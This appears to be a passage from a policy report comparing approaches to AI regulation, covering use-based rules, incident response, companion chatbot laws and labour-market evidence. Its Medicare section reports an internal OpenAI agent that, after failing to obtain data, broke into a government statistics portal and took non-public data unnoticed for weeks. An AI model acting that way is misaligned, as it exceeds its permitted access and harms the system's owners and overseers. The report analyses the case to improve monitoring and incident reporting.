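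The list of high-risk uses is harder to correct when it omits a whole area. The Commission can add uses by itself only within the areas already listed, so it could add a new kind of software for managing employees, but covering friendship would require new legislation. A companion chatbot that a lonely teenager talks to for six hours a day must tell her that it is a machine, but the Act's rules for particular uses require little else unless the chatbot is manipulative enough to be banned.

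Herbosch argues that the list covers both too much and too little. A fairly harmless program in a listed area may be subject to the full set of duties, while a "low-risk" system can do as much damage as a high-risk one and be subject to almost none. The Learned Hand test avoids this problem because the court considers the actual danger in each case. But the court usually does so after the injury, and a company can't be sure beforehand what it will decide. A list gives companies more certainty but puts some systems in the wrong category.

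### Is AI a product?

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Anton Leicht objects more broadly that product rules judge each use by its own harms and so cannot weigh those harms against benefits elsewhere. The same general knowledge that makes a model a good tutor may also help a criminal. Groups worried about fraud, jobs or biological weapons will each ask for restrictions in their own field, and together these restrictions could cripple a technology that does more good than harm.

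This argument is good for some capabilities, but it applies less widely than Leicht suggests. A regulator who treats each use separately can allow tutoring and punish fraud without weighing one against the other. The trade-off is unavoidable only where punishment comes too late or the criminal is out of reach. Someone planning a biological attack, for example, will not obey a rule to register high-risk uses. For dangers like that, a government has to regulate the model itself or access to it, which may hinder some tutoring.

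Leicht also expects autonomous agents to make it harder to tell whether a developer is responsible for a faulty product or a user is responsible for misusing it. An agent may work for several people at once, or follow instructions so vague that its actions reflect nobody's wishes. He is right that strict liability, which holds someone responsible however careful they were, could discourage companies from deploying agents at all. But the law already covers assistants who use their own judgement, since employers are generally responsible for what their employees do at work, even when they did not foresee it. That rule would not help if an agent had no identifiable owner, so a register of agents might matter more than a new theory of liability.

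Leicht's most important point is that effects build up across many products. Some researchers blame smartphones and social media for worsening mental health among teenagers. If they are right, no single phone or app did the damage, and a regulator who had reviewed each one before release would probably have approved them all. Leicht concludes that governments should regulate the inputs to AI, including the companies that develop it and the control of data and computing power. He accepts that this approach would allow some preventable scams and job losses.

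The smartphone example supports his criticism better than his remedy. A regulator who had inspected phone makers or counted the chips they bought would not have discovered what was happening to teenagers either, because that required studying the teenagers. One common response, restricting phones in schools, regulates a particular setting.

People who prefer to regulate uses raise the same difficulty about regulating models, because tests of a model don't reveal how safe it will be in a particular use. A chatbot trained to respond safely to someone in distress may still have its safeguards weaken over a very long conversation. A hospital can make a mediocre model safe by having a doctor check every result, or make a good one dangerous by giving the doctor ten seconds per patient. Since 2024, US government guidance has required federal agencies to assess uses of AI that affect people's rights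 or safety, in the setting where staff will rely on them. The Trump administration kept that approach.

Rules for models therefore make sense when a capability is dangerous in almost anyone's hands and only a few companies can supply it, while rules for uses work better when the harm depends on staff, procedures and the people affected. Herbosch, who is critical of most of the Act, thinks its record-keeping duties for model providers can keep regulators informed about future capabilities, and these duties seem to have inspired a transparency law in California. This role for model rules is modest but useful, because someone has to identify new capabilities before sector regulators can prepare for them.

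### Ten employers and one program

Rules for specific uses of AI work best when an identifiable organisation makes a decision, the person affected can complain, and the harm shows up in individual cases. Hiring, lending, medical devices and fake nudes fit this description fairly well. The rules work less well when every individual case looks acceptable and the harm comes from their combined effect.

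Hiring can produce both sorts of harm. Suppose ten employers in a town each have a 50 percent chance of rejecting a certain qualified applicant. If they judge her independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 1 in 1,024. If they all buy the same program and it gives the same answer every time, the chance is 1 in 2. Each employer is as likely to reject her as before, so an audit of any one of them would not reveal that the town now has a group of qualified people whom none of the ten will hire.

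Regulating AI by its applications misses other changes for similar reasons. A rule about fair hiring does not apply to a job that a company never advertises because AI does the work. An insurer can have lawful grounds for every claim it refuses and still refuse more claims from small clinics than from hospitals. AI that a company uses only for its own AI research may not appear on any list of uses. Marchiori and colleagues propose a social disruptiveness test as one way to identify such changes.

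Regulators could detect some of these patterns by comparing cases across organisations. In the example of the ten employers, a labour inspectorate would need to know which program each employer used and whether the same people were failing at all ten. It could start with the public database in which the EU will require providers to register many high-risk systems. But the database would not show how many employers use each system, so the inspectorate would also have to ask the employers.

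## Responding to AI incidents

Supporters of incident response prefer to wait for a harm or near miss and then correct its causes, rather than list dangerous uses in advance. They think this suits a technology whose effects nobody has predicted well.

### The case for small steps

*The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), by the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, makes the classic argument for changing policy in small steps. Lindblom argued that nobody can solve a complicated problem the way textbooks told officials to, by ranking their goals, listing every possible policy, predicting the results and choosing the best. People disagree about goals, and often discover what they want only when they have to choose between real proposals. Officials therefore compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and Lindblom thought they were right to do so. A small change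 resembles earlier ones, so officials have some idea what it will do. If they guessed wrong, they soon find out and can reverse the change before much depends on it.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. Legislators can't gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge they would need, so they have to guess where a technology is going. The largest companies then shape the rules, which agencies find hard to update. Dickinson would leave most of the work to courts, which apply old principles of fraud, negligence and contract to new facts. A court decides one dispute at a time, so a mistaken judgment usually does less damage than a mistaken statute.

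AI governance can advance in modest steps, each within somebody's authority, and still leave help for the people affected until last. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in North Carolina, drawing on interviews with nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and 49 governance documents from 19 states. Agencies' AI systems already had to be reported to the state, but the means for a resident to challenge a decision made with AI were still only advisory. Agencies were supposed to notify people whom AI might affect, but a person who received no notice had no enforceable right.

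### What accidents taught aviation and medicine

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. A United crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

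Aviation is close to an ideal case for incident response. Everyone notices a crash, investigators have flight recorders and a legal right to the wreckage, and an airline can change a procedure within days.

Disasters also shaped drug regulation, but the resulting laws required checks before a drug could be sold. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. After thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress also required proof that drugs work. Incidents can therefore justify acting in advance, once people know what kind of harm to test for.

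### Policy windows and focusing events

Political scientists have studied why some disasters lead to new laws and others do not. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three streams that develop mostly independently. They are the problems people want solved, the proposals that experts and officials have been developing, often for years, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. When the three come together, a policy window opens briefly. Someone with a proposal ready can use it, even if the proposal was originally meant for a different problem.

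Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined the events that open such windows, which he called focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or show that greater harm is possible, and the harm is concentrated in a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 fits this description. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for over a decade before the spill, and it passed a law in August 1990. Birkland found that a disaster's effect depends heavily on whether an organised group is ready to use it.

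On this view, an incident determines when a government acts, but the content of the law comes largely from proposals written before it. Responding to incidents would therefore not avoid the guesswork of prediction, because those proposals contain guesses too.

### The Medicare portal, June 2026

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian government institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

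| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
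| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 10 November | The government announces a new regulator | 144 |

More than half of the 92 days may have passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. It found the breach by reviewing billions of past agent runs. If a law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, the email would have arrived almost four weeks earlier, but the agent's actions could still have gone unnoticed for 54 days. A reporting deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor agents while they run.

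The government itself lost another nine days. The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls OpenAI's disclosure inadequate but also criticises the government's procedures. Officials had designed and tested these for malicious attacks, but this intrusion came from an AI research assistant that had gone too far. The government was slow to consider what the incident meant for policy because nobody was sure how new the situation was. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises and describes the breach as "a new kind of cyber incident".

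Australia's planned AI safety regulator could fine AI companies that neglect security, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that take no reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. It was unclear whether the Medicare breach had violated any existing law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

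Kingdon's theory fits this case well. National AI standards were already in preparation, and the breach gave ministers a reason to make them stricter and binding. Birkland's definition fits less well, because the public learned of the event three months late and the damage was slight. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patient records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor.

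The response was much larger than the harm. Lindblom's method would have meant repairing the portal and requiring faster notice. A new regulator and a possible criminal offence make sense only if worse incidents are likely. PM&C expects worse incidents as AI systems become more capable, which is reasonable because OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed comparable incidents elsewhere. The Australian government had to rely on a forecast like this to decide what the breach meant.

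### Companion chatbots, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of growing isolation and attachment to a companion chatbot. A lawsuit filed that October blamed the company behind it, Character.AI. California state senator Steve Padilla cited the death when he proposed a bill to regulate such chatbots, and the governor signed it on 13 October 2025, about twenty months after Setzer died.

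*Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

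The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (April 2025) analyses an earlier draft of the bill, which would have banned rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that can make a product hard to put down. The draft also required outside audits and a count of how often chatbots themselves raised the subject of suicide. Industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, opposed the bill. The final law contains none of these provisions. It covers the crisis at the end of a case like Setzer's better than the months of dependence before it.

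Lawmakers then kept adjusting, much as Lindblom would have advised. By September 2026, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, most of them due to take effect in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, find that all twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to detect signs of suicidal thinking. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include measures against emotional dependence and manipulative engagement tactics. That month California passed a second law, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.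 In October, New York, which already had a companion chatbot law, barred chatbots with any of twelve kinds of unsafe features from serving minors, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

States have responded to these incidents fairly quickly, but they could end up with fifty different laws, and they have done little to measure the effects. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states in 2026. Individual deaths can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides, because some of the millions of teenage users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect, and nobody reports the suicides that chatbots prevent by persuading teenagers to call a helpline. California's referral counts won't settle the question either, since a rise could mean more distress,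 more users or better detection. A useful study would compare similar teenagers with and without access to chatbots, or states whose laws took effect at different times.

### The school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November, describes how Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

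These explanations can all be partly true. If an old database still listed the building as military, a human planner with a paper map might have made the same mistake. But 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Even if the software worked as intended, AI could have contributed to the deaths by producing targets faster than anyone could check them, and someone looking only for a software error would miss that cause.

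Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. After an airliner crashes, independent investigators can normally examine the flight recorders and publish what they find. In this case, the organisation responsible for the strike holds the records, and even the company that supplied the model may be unable to see them.

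Whether Minab counts as an AI incident therefore depends on what would have happened without AI, which outsiders cannot establish. The classification affects how a government responds. It will update its maps if it blames old intelligence, or limit how many targets its officers may approve in an hour if it blames speed.

### Harm that never becomes an incident

Incident response works if harms are small, visible, attributable and reversible. The Medicare breach was small and attributable, but it became visible only because OpenAI looked for it and told the government. The deaths linked to chatbots were visible but irreversible, and their cause is disputed. The harm in Minab was visible, irreversible and very hard to attribute.

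Other changes produce no event. A worker whom a company never hires has no accident to report, and neither does a small clinic that slowly loses income to an insurer with better software. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government could gradually stop needing its citizens' taxes, which might also happen without any identifiable incident. Gaikwad and colleagues add that diffuse harms rarely produce organised victims or an obvious culprit. Birkland's theory suggests that this matters because a policy window is of little use without a group ready to use it.

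Attribution is also harder when the harm is common. Doctors connected thalidomide with birth defects within a few years, partly because the defects were unusual. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which many patients would have had anyway, and it stayed on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004. Many possible harms from AI, such as loneliness, unemployment and bad medical advice, were also common before AI, so finding its contribution requires statistics about whole populations.

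The most serious difficulty is that some AI incidents may be irreversible. Society survives a plane crash and can learn from it, but an AI-assisted biological attack or a permanent loss of control over AI might leave little opportunity for correction. Studying near misses could help prevent such disasters, as it does in aviation, but only if the near misses happen first and somebody recognises them.

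Postponing AI rules is not a neutral choice for a government that is also paying for faster development. In The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment*, Doezema and Frahm argue that governments are already involved in AI's development because they fund research and promote adoption. In May 2023, for example, the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for new AI institutes.

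### Databases built from the news

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents so that developers and regulators can learn from them. The AI Incident Database, which started in 2020, relies mainly on published reports that people submit and editors review. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches news articles automatically. These collections are useful for finding examples, but their contents depend largely on which incidents journalists choose to cover.

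Suppose that in one year self-driving cars cause 10 deaths, and faulty software wrongly refuses 100,000 people a welfare payment. If newspapers cover half of the deaths and one in 10,000 of the refusals, a database built from news reports will contain 5 deaths and 10 refusals. The refusals were 10,000 times as common as the deaths, but in the database they look only twice as common. Incidents in countries with little English-language press, or inside companies and armies, are likely to be missing altogether.

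Trends in incident counts are unreliable too. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* reported 233 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 percent more than for 2023. AI could have become more dangerous, but a 56 percent increase in use or greater interest from journalists could also explain the rise. Airlines can calculate an accident rate by dividing accidents by flights, but people outside the AI companies usually can't calculate a similar rate for agents because they don't know how many tasks agents attempt.

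### Overreaction to vivid cases

A striking case can also lead lawmakers to overreact or worry about the wrong thing. Dickinson traces a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press through comic books and video games to ChatGPT. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser give an example of misplaced fear in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. In the early days of steam trains, authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, but neglected boilers that could explode.

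In September 2026, California's governor signed the chatbot limits and, on the same day, a social media law that critics consider an overreaction. It requires social media companies to remove "addictive" features such as endless scrolling for users under 16, or to exclude those users entirely. According to Lecher, the Electronic Frontier Foundation says the definition is so broad that it amounts to a ban and would cut young people off from essential information.

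Dickinson's history is a useful warning, but a list of panics is poor evidence of how often fear is mistaken. It needs to be compared with cases where people worried too little, such as leaded petrol and asbestos. The courts, his preferred remedy, miss most of the harms that incident databases miss, because an injured person must identify a defendant and prove the cause. California's chatbot law partly combines legislation with lawsuits, because the legislature set the duties and injured users can enforce them in court.

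### How much evidence should governments wait for?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that demands for evidence can become a way to avoid acting. They accept that evidence is irreplaceable, but argue that because the available evidence is skewed, too high a standard can lead governments to neglect whole classes of risk. AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish, and harms that are easy to measure or have happened before are easier to study. The paper compares today's debate with those over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when companies called for more research partly to delay regulation.

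The paper proposes starting with rules that produce evidence. It lists 15 goals for these rules, including model registration, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. A government can require a company to report dangerous behaviour without first proving that the behaviour is common.

Some researchers who call for evidence-based policy want much the same thing. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argues that policy should draw on evidence and help to generate it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do until the evidence arrives. Anyone who wants to restrict a model before then needs a reason to think the danger is real, and Dickinson would reply that lawmakers have been confidently wrong about such things for centuries. Reporting rules also cost money, which large companies can afford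 more easily than small ones.

The comparison with tobacco is only partly convincing. By the mid-1960s, strong evidence already showed that smoking causes cancer, so asking for more was often a tactic. For some of the most serious AI risks, the evidence is limited, and people can ask for more in good faith. But this objection does little to weaken the paper's main proposal, since limited evidence is a good reason to collect more.

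Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. The International AI Safety Report, which Gaikwad and colleagues cite, calls this an evidence dilemma. The Regulatory Review rejects the idea that governments get only one chance to act. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want rules that change as evidence comes in, though they admit that institutions prefer stability and that it is often hard to agree on a rule a second time.

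Collecting evidence does not ensure that anyone will use it. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel examined eight European digital laws, including the AI Act. About three quarters require someone to collect some data on their effects, but only the European Commission can start a revision of any of the eight, and the conditions for doing so are mostly vague. He compares the result to an immune system that can detect an infection but not fight it. He proposes letting national authorities and technical bodies start a review when harm passes a fixed threshold. That would help, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and for harms that nobody has seen yet, that choice has to be based on a theory.

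### What theories need from incident reports

Incident reports also help people who do make predictions, because they can show where a theory is wrong. According to the diffusion account, AI does damage when somebody deploys it. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal during internal training and evaluation, before any customer had used it. One minor breach does not refute the account, but a steady series of such breaches would mean governments cannot wait until deployment to act.

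The same reports could test the other accounts. If companies published how many tasks their agents attempted and how many went wrong, researchers could see whether reliability was improving as fast as capability. Reports on internal systems would give outsiders some view of the models that matter most in the acceleration account. The time between a harm and a protective rule, which was about twenty months for California's first chatbot law, is relevant to the institutional question of how quickly people who lose out can get help.

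An incident report should cover more than the damage. The Medicare case suggests that it should also include the agent's task, the missing safeguards, how the company found the breach, how many other runs it searched, and how likely that search was to catch similar cases. Without the last two, readers can't tell whether one known breach among billions of runs means that such behaviour is extremely rare or that OpenAI seldom detects it. Australia's review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. This would capture some near misses, which newspapers rarely hear about and which offer lessons with the least harm.

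## The evidence on whether capability or adoption sets the pace

Statistics on AI's abilities, its use, the economy and jobs offer another way to test the theories. If capability sets the pace of social change, a big improvement in AI should affect companies, wages and schools within a year or two, and faster progress should bring faster change. If adoption sets the pace, the effects should take years, and better models should speed them up only a little. AI improved so quickly in 2025 and 2026 that the two predictions should by now be distinguishable in the data.

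However, most of the job figures available in December 2026 describe the summer or earlier, when people worked with weaker models. An effect that seems to be missing may not have shown up in the data yet.

### Freelance projects as a test of capability

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on whole jobs, while most AI benchmarks test pieces of a job. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production, game design and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

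The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's newest model succeeded on 41.3 percent in November 2026, while the other models in the comparison scored between 17.9 and 21.3 percent. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, and about half of the increase came from the newest model.

How much that matters to a client depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking the result costs $40. A client who tries AI first, and hires the freelancer whenever it fails, pays $60 per job plus $200 for each failure. With a success rate of 2.5 percent, the average cost is $255, which is more than hiring the freelancer from the start. With 41.3 percent, it is $177. The break-even success rate is 30 percent, which the best models passed in one release.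 If checking costs $150, because the client has to inspect every measurement in a set of building plans, AI has to succeed 85 percent of the time to be worth trying.

Capability could therefore set the pace, with change coming in jumps. AI might improve for years without changing a trade, until a new model makes it worthwhile for half of the trade's clients. Change would take much longer in trades where checking AI's work is expensive, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect.

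The score also doesn't distinguish an agent that always succeeds on 41 percent of the projects from one that succeeds 41 percent of the time on every project. Clients would soon learn which projects to hand to the first agent, but they would have to check everything the second one did. Running each project ten times would show which case is closer to the truth.

The acceleration account predicted rapid gains like these. The diffusion account doesn't forecast capability, so these gains don't contradict it, but they do weaken one of its supporting arguments. Kapoor and Narayanan expected unwritten knowledge to slow the step from capability to application, and agents now complete many projects from a written brief alone. However, the index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or cooperating with a team, which is where unwritten knowledge matters most.

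### Who uses AI, and for how much of their work

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that 25.0 percent of American workplaces used AI in the latest Census Bureau figures, up 0.4 percentage points, and that 28.2 percent expected to use it within six months. The current share is 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. If use kept rising by about 3 points every six months, three quarters of workplaces would have AI in about eight years. By comparison, electric motors took about thirty years to go from 5 to 78 percent of factory power.

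The Census Bureau counts a workplace as an AI user if it uses AI in any business function, so one employee using a chatbot may be enough. The Bureau adopted this wording in November 2025, and earlier figures are not directly comparable with later ones.

Surveys of workers give a much higher figure. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites studies in which nearly half of American workers used AI. The two figures are compatible because the Census survey counts a corner shop and a head office as one workplace each. If nine shops with five employees each don't use AI and one office with 255 employees does, 10 percent of workplaces use it, but 85 percent of employees work in one that does. Actual use is similarly uneven. More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use AI, while growth has slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees. Some people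 also use AI without telling their employer.

Neither figure measures how intensively people use AI, and adoption is much lower by measures that do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, estimates that 5.7 percent of work tasks were done with AI assistance at the end of 2025. If about half of American workers used AI, the average user had help with one task in nine. AI itself does an even smaller share of the work. Korinek and colleagues' estimates for mid-2026 have AI doing 10 percent of the work in 14 percent of tasks, which implies 1.4 percent of all work.

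Curious visitors are less likely to inflate revenue, because customers have to keep paying. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Todd. That equals about 0.3 percent of the American economy, though some of the money comes from abroad. Some also comes from start-ups spending their investors' money, and that spending may not last.

Programming shows how fast paid use of AI can grow where little has to change first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had annualized revenue of more than $500 million in September 2025 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). By April 2026 the figure had passed $2.5 billion, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Programmers can easily check the AI's work by running it, and they need no licence or new building.

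The diffusion account predicted the wide gap between having access to AI and relying on it, but not $100 billion in revenue three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Its supporters can reply that AI is still spreading slowly in hospitals and courts. That is probably true, but this reply limits the theory to particular industries, and programming is a significant exception. The acceleration account predicted that programmers would adopt AI first, and it is consistent with slow adoption outside AI companies.

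### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). That means output rose by about 1.1 percent in three months. The government had revised the figure upwards, partly because of business investment in AI and partly because of consumer spending.

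Building a data centre adds to output whether or not anybody benefits from the AI inside it. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that yearly investment in AI hardware has risen by $697 billion since 2022, or 2.1 percent of GDP. Spread evenly over the period, that would add a little over half a percentage point to growth each year. The contribution in any one quarter could be much larger, or it could be smaller because statisticians subtract imports from GDP and the United States imports many of its chips and servers. So construction explains part of the 4.3 percent, but we can't tell how much from the investment total alone.

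Output per hour of work is a better guide to whether AI makes people more productive. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026) reports the increase from the third quarter of the previous year to the same quarter this year. That increase is at the low end of the range for the past two years. If AI were already transforming ordinary office work, productivity growth should have risen over those years.

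These figures would not show a small effect. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI had raised productivity by only about 0.25 percent in total by mid-2026, and productivity growth varies by more than that from one quarter to the next. The data therefore fit Acemoglu's low forecast, Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario and the diffusion account equally well. They fit the fastest models badly. GATE's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 would require growth to rise more than fivefold within a year. The productivity J-curve could also hide some of the gains.

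Workers are also receiving a smaller share of what the economy produces. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Task-based models predict a fall when machines take over tasks, and the institutional account predicts that income will move towards whoever owns the machines. But high profits at a few chip makers would also lower the share, even if no worker had lost a task to AI. A breakdown by industry would help distinguish these explanations, because a fall concentrated among heavy users of AI, such as publishers and banks, would be much better evidence of automation than one concentrated among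 its suppliers.

### Layoffs and missing hires

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the 1.6 million people whom American employers laid off in September 2026. The count includes only announced cuts, so it leaves out jobs that companies decide not to advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. It can also include layoffs that AI didn't cause, since blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales.

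The monthly numbers are a reason to distrust these attributions. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Lichtenberg quotes. AI's ability to replace people did not fall that much between May and October, so companies' explanations must depend heavily on something else, such as fashion or the state of the economy.

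Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries as of June, using its own model, which is meant to capture hiring as well as firing. Meanwhile, construction work connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished. Lichtenberg concludes that AI's biggest measurable effect on hiring so far comes from building the hardware.

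A larger estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. They extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present and compared it with actual employment. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the trend leads to about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual figure of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

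The estimate is very sensitive to the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the expected number would be about 32.3 million, and nearly three quarters of the gap would disappear. The researchers mention high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible explanations. The end of the boom is an incomplete explanation, because it should bring employment back to its old path, and employment is now well below that path. But companies could have overcorrected, or high interest rates could explain the rest of the gap.

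*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a possible reason why AI has not yet caused a wave of layoffs. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. Goldman expects AI to follow the same pattern, with most displacement coming after 2027, and estimates that it could eventually displace up to 9 percent of workers. On this view, neither capability nor adoption fully sets the timing, because companies may already know how to manage with fewer people but wait for a downturn to cut jobs.

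This theory makes a clear prediction about the next recession, but until one comes, a lack of layoffs doesn't count against it. The diffusion account predicted few layoffs by now, so it doesn't rely on the absence of a recession to explain why there have been so few.

### The 22-year-olds

The most detailed evidence that AI affects jobs comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who analysed payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then tracked employment by age. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups between November 2022 and June 2026, and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it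 had grown at the same rate as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

Older workers show no comparable gap, and overall employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them work. Task-based models predict this difference. The institutional account helps explain why young workers lose out, since a company that wants fewer staff can stop hiring, and applicants have no contract or union to help them resist.

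Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms, and when they account for interest rates and remote work. It shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the gap also opened before ChatGPT was released. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

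The gap started to open in 2023, yet even in October 2025 the best AI agent could complete only one freelance project in forty. Those young workers cannot have lost out to AI that did the whole job. AI may have made senior staff quick enough to need fewer assistants, which requires much less capability. Employers may also have held back on hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or the early part of the gap may have had little to do with AI.

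In *Graduating into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) measured exposure to generative AI by degree subject. For each subject, they calculated the exposure of the occupations that graduates entered before generative AI became common, so later changes in where people find work cannot distort the measure. They found that the most exposed new graduates are 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earn 13 percent less, partly because more of them go into lower-paying sectors.

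In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute doubts that AI is the main cause, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed occupations. This is good evidence that something else is hurting young workers in general. It doesn't rule out that AI adds to the harm, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly account for the wider problem by comparing young people with other young people.

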